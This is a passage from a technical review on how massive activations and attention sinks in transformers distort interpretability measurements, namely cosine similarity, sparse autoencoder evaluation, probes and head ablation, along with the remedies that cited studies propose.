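The most reliable remedy that Timkey and van Schijndel tested was to standardize each dimension, using its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over a large set of tokens:

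$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Subtracting the mean is not always enough. If the large dimension in the example varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 100, it still makes up about 93% of the squared length after subtraction. This is roughly what happened in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large dimensions also had very high variance.

Earlier studies had reported that the last layers represent word meaning poorly, but after standardization, similarities in those layers matched human ratings about as well as similarities in the middle layers. Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed the dominant dimensions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The models' predictions hardly changed, so cosine similarity in those layers had mostly measured dimensions with little effect on the predictions.

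### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few directions at a time. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to a recognizable concept. They usually judge an SAE by how much of the vectors' variance it explains, and a feature by how much worse the model predicts text when that feature is removed.

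Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that massive activations undermine both measures. In the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If this direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the total unexplained share is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{1} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}},$$

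where $U_1$ is the unexplained share along that direction and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything else. SAEs reproduce the first direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{total}}$ is close to $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. In Qwen2.5 7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first direction.

The ranking of features fails for a different reason. An SAE can rebuild the first direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. The common TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, so training does little to favor the single feature. Each training run then produces a different group. Removing one member of the group breaks the cancellation and badly damages the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important.

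In the five most affected models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features had a close match in a second training run, compared with 47–63% of all features. A researcher who built a circuit from the top-ranked features would therefore get a mostly different circuit after retraining the SAE.

Delisle and Tan suggest two remedies. One is to subtract the first direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the models with this problem, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then had a match. The other is to keep an existing SAE and leave out features that point even slightly along the first direction. This excluded at most 4% of features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had a match.

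They also tested whether the new rankings identify more useful features. In Pythia 1.4B, they tried to change the model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. The success rate rose from zero to 37.5% with the first remedy and 31.9% with the second. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, it reached only 2.0% and 4.2%. Written descriptions of the top features became less accurate in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, where the original ranking was less distorted.

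### How current projects treat BOS and extreme values

Many projects exclude the BOS token from SAE training. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, leaves out BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens and scales all vectors by one fixed number. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also excludes BOS and padding. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) drops BOS tokens when training transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate a feed-forward block, because they made training less stable.

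Other projects deal with the size of the vectors directly. According to Delisle and Tan, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalize each token's vector first, and Qwen Scope removes extremely long vectors but doesn't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried several cutoffs on early and middle layers, and each removed only about 0.8% of tokens. Without the filter, the unexplained share outside the first direction was about 90 to 220 times the total unexplained share. With the filter, it was within about 3% of the total.

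Excluding special tokens does not always solve the problem. Gemma Scope 2 excludes them, but the unexplained share of variance is still about twice as high outside the first direction as it is overall. The table gives the percentage of variance along the first direction in texts of up to 128 tokens, and shows why no single rule works for every model.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
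|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no BOS added | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Leaving out the first position removes the distortion from massive activations in GPT-2, and in Llama if the text starts with BOS. Without BOS, later tokens in Llama apparently carry massive activations, as they do in Pythia and Qwen. In Gemma, leaving out the first position had little effect, probably because padding before the text had shifted BOS to a later position. Checking the norm of each token's activation vector is safer than assuming where the massive activations are.

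An SAE trained without vectors that have very large norms can't reconstruct them. Delisle and Tan trained one this way for GPT-2, then replaced the model's vectors with the SAE's output at every token. The model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 with an SAE trained on all tokens. Researchers who exclude tokens from training should therefore keep the model's original vectors at those tokens when they substitute the SAE's output elsewhere.

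### Probes

Massive activations distort probes much less than they distort cosine similarity. Delisle and Tan trained probes to classify texts by topic, sentiment or emotion, using each text's average vector. Removing the first direction changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models. Probes that used only this direction scored 38–40%, while guessing would score about 35% if all classes were equally common. Unlike cosine similarity, a probe learns how much weight to give each direction, so it can ignore a large one that doesn't help.

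The risk is greater if the quantity of interest depends on position. Delisle and Tan also used probes to predict how surprising the next token would be. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the full vector explained 55% of the variance, but only 19% without the first direction. This is probably because the first direction identifies the BOS token, and the token after BOS is very hard to guess. The probe can therefore do well by recognizing BOS, without any information about how predictable the rest of the text is. Excluding the first position from the probe's data would prevent this.

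### Ablation and patching

Attention maps and probes can't show that a head causes a behavior. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers came to alter heads for this purpose. The result depends on what replaces the head's output. Let $\mu$ be a head's average output over a set of reference texts and $\delta(x)$ the part that depends on the current text $x$:

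$$o(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$$

Suppose 95% of the output is constant and 5% is content, so that $\mu$ has length 0.95 and $\delta(x)$ has length 0.05. Zero ablation removes both parts and changes the output by about 0.95 if they are perpendicular. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$ and changes the output by 0.05. Activation patching uses the output from a different prompt, which swaps one $\delta$ for another and changes the output by about 0.07 if the two are unrelated.

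The constant part of the head's output is the same whichever name the model has to repeat, so it can't help the model choose the right one. Removing it, as zero ablation does, can still ruin the answer because later layers depend on it, as they do on the massive activations in Llama 2. If damage were proportional to the size of the change, the head would look 19 times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

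*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same split in a study of reasoning models but uses zero ablation, partly because mean ablation had shown only weak differences between groups of heads in preliminary tests. Zero ablation is reasonable for testing what happens when the heads are completely off. However, weak differences under mean ablation may mean that these heads matter more for the constant part of their output than for anything specific to the task.

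In some heads, zero and mean ablation have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of math problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. The effect of the GSM8K heads must therefore come mainly from content that varies between texts.

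Mean ablation can also go wrong if the mean is taken over tokens that aren't comparable. If one token in 100 is a sink with a value of 2,600 in some dimension and the others are near zero, the average is 26, which is far too small for the sink and far too large for every other token. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along the first direction with an average and measured the loss.

| Model | Unchanged | Average over all tokens | Average for the same position |
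|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Using an average for each position is harmless in GPT-2 and Llama, where the massive activations occur at BOS or the first word. It still damages Qwen, where they also occur at later tokens whose positions vary between texts. A separate average for tokens with massive activations would probably work better for Qwen.

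The choice of reference texts also affects the result of mean ablation. Suppose a head writes a vector $v$ when a name has occurred before and nothing otherwise. If every reference prompt repeats a name, the head's average output at that position is $v$, so mean ablation changes nothing and the head looks irrelevant. If half of the prompts repeat a name, the average is $v/2$, and the ablation removes half of the head's contribution. The reference texts should therefore include some on which the head is dormant.

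A mistake in the ablation code can also produce the wrong ranking of heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the common mistake of zeroing part of the attention block's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads together. On a copying task, the resulting importance scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. After correcting the mistake, the study compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets, some matched by layer. The five heads clearly had a larger effect on new prompts, but it was uncertain whether they were specific to the task. For a sink head, a good control group would be other heads in the same layer with equally strong sinks.

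If removing a sink head damages a model, that also doesn't show that losing the sink caused the damage. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that removing the heads that attend to BOS already harmed Pythia and OLMo after about 2 billion tokens of training, when the heads' attention to BOS was still far from fully developed. In OLMoE, these heads' preference for BOS became six times as strong between two later checkpoints, but removing them did about the same damage at both.

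### Prompts with and without a BOS token

Leaving out the BOS token can change which circuit an analysis finds. In Llama, the first ordinary word usually becomes the sink instead, so connections from that word may appear in the circuit for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Gemma 7B loses its massive activations without BOS. Heads that would otherwise be dormant may then add content to the residual stream, and the analysis may pick out other heads that compensate for that content.

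TransformerLens, a software library for studying model internals, adds BOS by default, even for models trained without it. Its source code notes, reproduced in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, explain that heads tend to use the first position "as a resting state". *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that developers of open models disagree on whether to use BOS in training, so no default can suit every model. In its experiments, models trained with and without BOS performed about equally well. The safest choice is the format the model was trained on, with a second run in the other format to see whether the circuit changes.

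Direct comparisons of circuits found with and without BOS are scarce. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) comes close. It removed all the connections from BOS within a circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random connections. The BOS connections contributed substantially, but about equally for all the groups of inputs in the study. They probably suppress competing attention rather than carry information about the answer. The effect seemed to shrink with model size, but memory limits ruled out tests on Pythia 1B and 1.4B.

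*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows how BOS could change the method a model uses. The paper constructs an induction head in which BOS makes predictions more cautious when there is little evidence. Suppose the current context has occurred $n$ times before, each occurrence has a score of $s$, and BOS has a score of $b$. If no other token gets much attention, the head's output is

$$o=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}v_k+c\,v_{\text{BOS}}}{n+c}, \qquad c=e^{\,b-s}.$$

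BOS therefore counts as $c$ additional observations, or pseudo-counts. With $c=1$, a single earlier occurrence gets 50% of the attention, while ten occurrences together get 91%. A model trained without BOS spread its attention over full and partial matches of the context. Of the two circuits, only the second would include partial matches. The version with BOS was constructed rather than trained, though, so the comparison doesn't show that a trained model would use BOS this way.

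### Narrow tasks and broad data

A head that looks constant on one set of prompts may be active on others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that their behavior on broad data rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested.

One head was known for measuring the width of a text line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broad data, it also linked the parts of long words and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only when the year was between 1000 and 1986, a limit that was not apparent from individual examples.

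Another head was known for selecting the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think its general function is to find the item the model is about to mention again, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

The study's results affect how we should separate a head's constant from its content, although the study isn't about sinks. An average over multiple-choice prompts would count anything the second head does on all of them as part of the constant. Broad data would show that some of this output is content, and how often the head is dormant.

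### Shared plumbing or part of the mechanism

Researchers who correct for sinks can treat them as a component shared across behaviors and subtract them before studying a particular one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide good evidence for this view, having found that tokens with massive activations provide nearly the same input in every text. A model may need this constant to work, but the constant doesn't explain how the model produces a particular behavior. Subtracting it also gives better results, as the SAE experiments show.

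The opposing view is that sinks show when each head is off, which any account of a behavior needs to explain. To see what subtraction leaves out, we can write a head's output for token $i$ as

$$o_i=A_{is}\,v_s+(1-A_{is})\,\bar o_i .$$

Here $A_{is}$ is the attention to the sink, $v_s$ is the sink's value, and $\bar o_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values, with the attention weights rescaled to add up to one. Subtracting the constant $v_s$ removes little of interest, but the factor $1-A_{is}$ can differ from token to token. If a name-copying head gives the sink 98% of its attention at most words and 10% where the name should appear, the factor rises from 0.02 to 0.9. If we ignored the sink, we could explain what the head copies but not why it doesn't copy names at every word.

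Current methods have trouble explaining why a model attends to particular tokens. Attribution graphs, which trace how features in a model influence one another, treat attention weights as fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, a graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about "Aunt Sally" by attending to "Sally", but not why.

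Their solution splits each attention score into interactions between features of the two tokens. For "Sally", it showed that the relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. However, Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly explain how tokens compete for attention. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and only the sink competes with it, "Sally" gets 95% of the attention when the sink's score is 0 and 5% when the sink's score is 6, but the method explains the score of 3 the same way in both cases.

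Luger and colleagues describe a similar gap. They want to know how often a head attends to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, but they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, which can't reveal such a rule. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B follows this rule, attending to BOS when the first kind of token is absent.

The two views are compatible if we separate what a sink contributes from how much attention it gets. The sink's value and its massive activations are nearly constant, so it makes sense to remove them from similarity scores, SAEs and estimates of a head's content. The attention to the sink can vary with the text, so a circuit analysis should report it for each head and token. Leaving the sink out omits part of the explanation when a head switches on and off within a prompt, but loses nothing when the head is dormant throughout every prompt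 in a study.

Using models without sinks would solve only some of these problems. Several measurements are easier in such models, especially if they also lack massive activations, but their heads still have to be off at some tokens. In a gated model, the gate takes over much of the role of $1-A_{is}$, and we would have to explain when it closes. Similarly, the ReLU head in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* needs no sink but still has to switch on at the trigger.

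*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers some support for the plumbing view. After additional training to make GPT-2's attention sparse, attention to BOS was close to zero from layer 5 on, and a circuit for copying text needed far fewer heads. But this training removes all kinds of unnecessary attention, so the circuit might have shrunk just as much if the sinks had stayed.

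A more direct test could use an ordinary model with sinks. Researchers could fix each head's attention to the sink at its average, let the rest of the circuit run normally, and compare how well the altered and unaltered circuits predict the model's output, both on prompts that call for the behavior and on prompts that don't. If the two circuits do equally well, the sinks support the behavior but aren't part of its mechanism. If the altered circuit copies names where the model would not, the changing attention to the sink is part of the mechanism.
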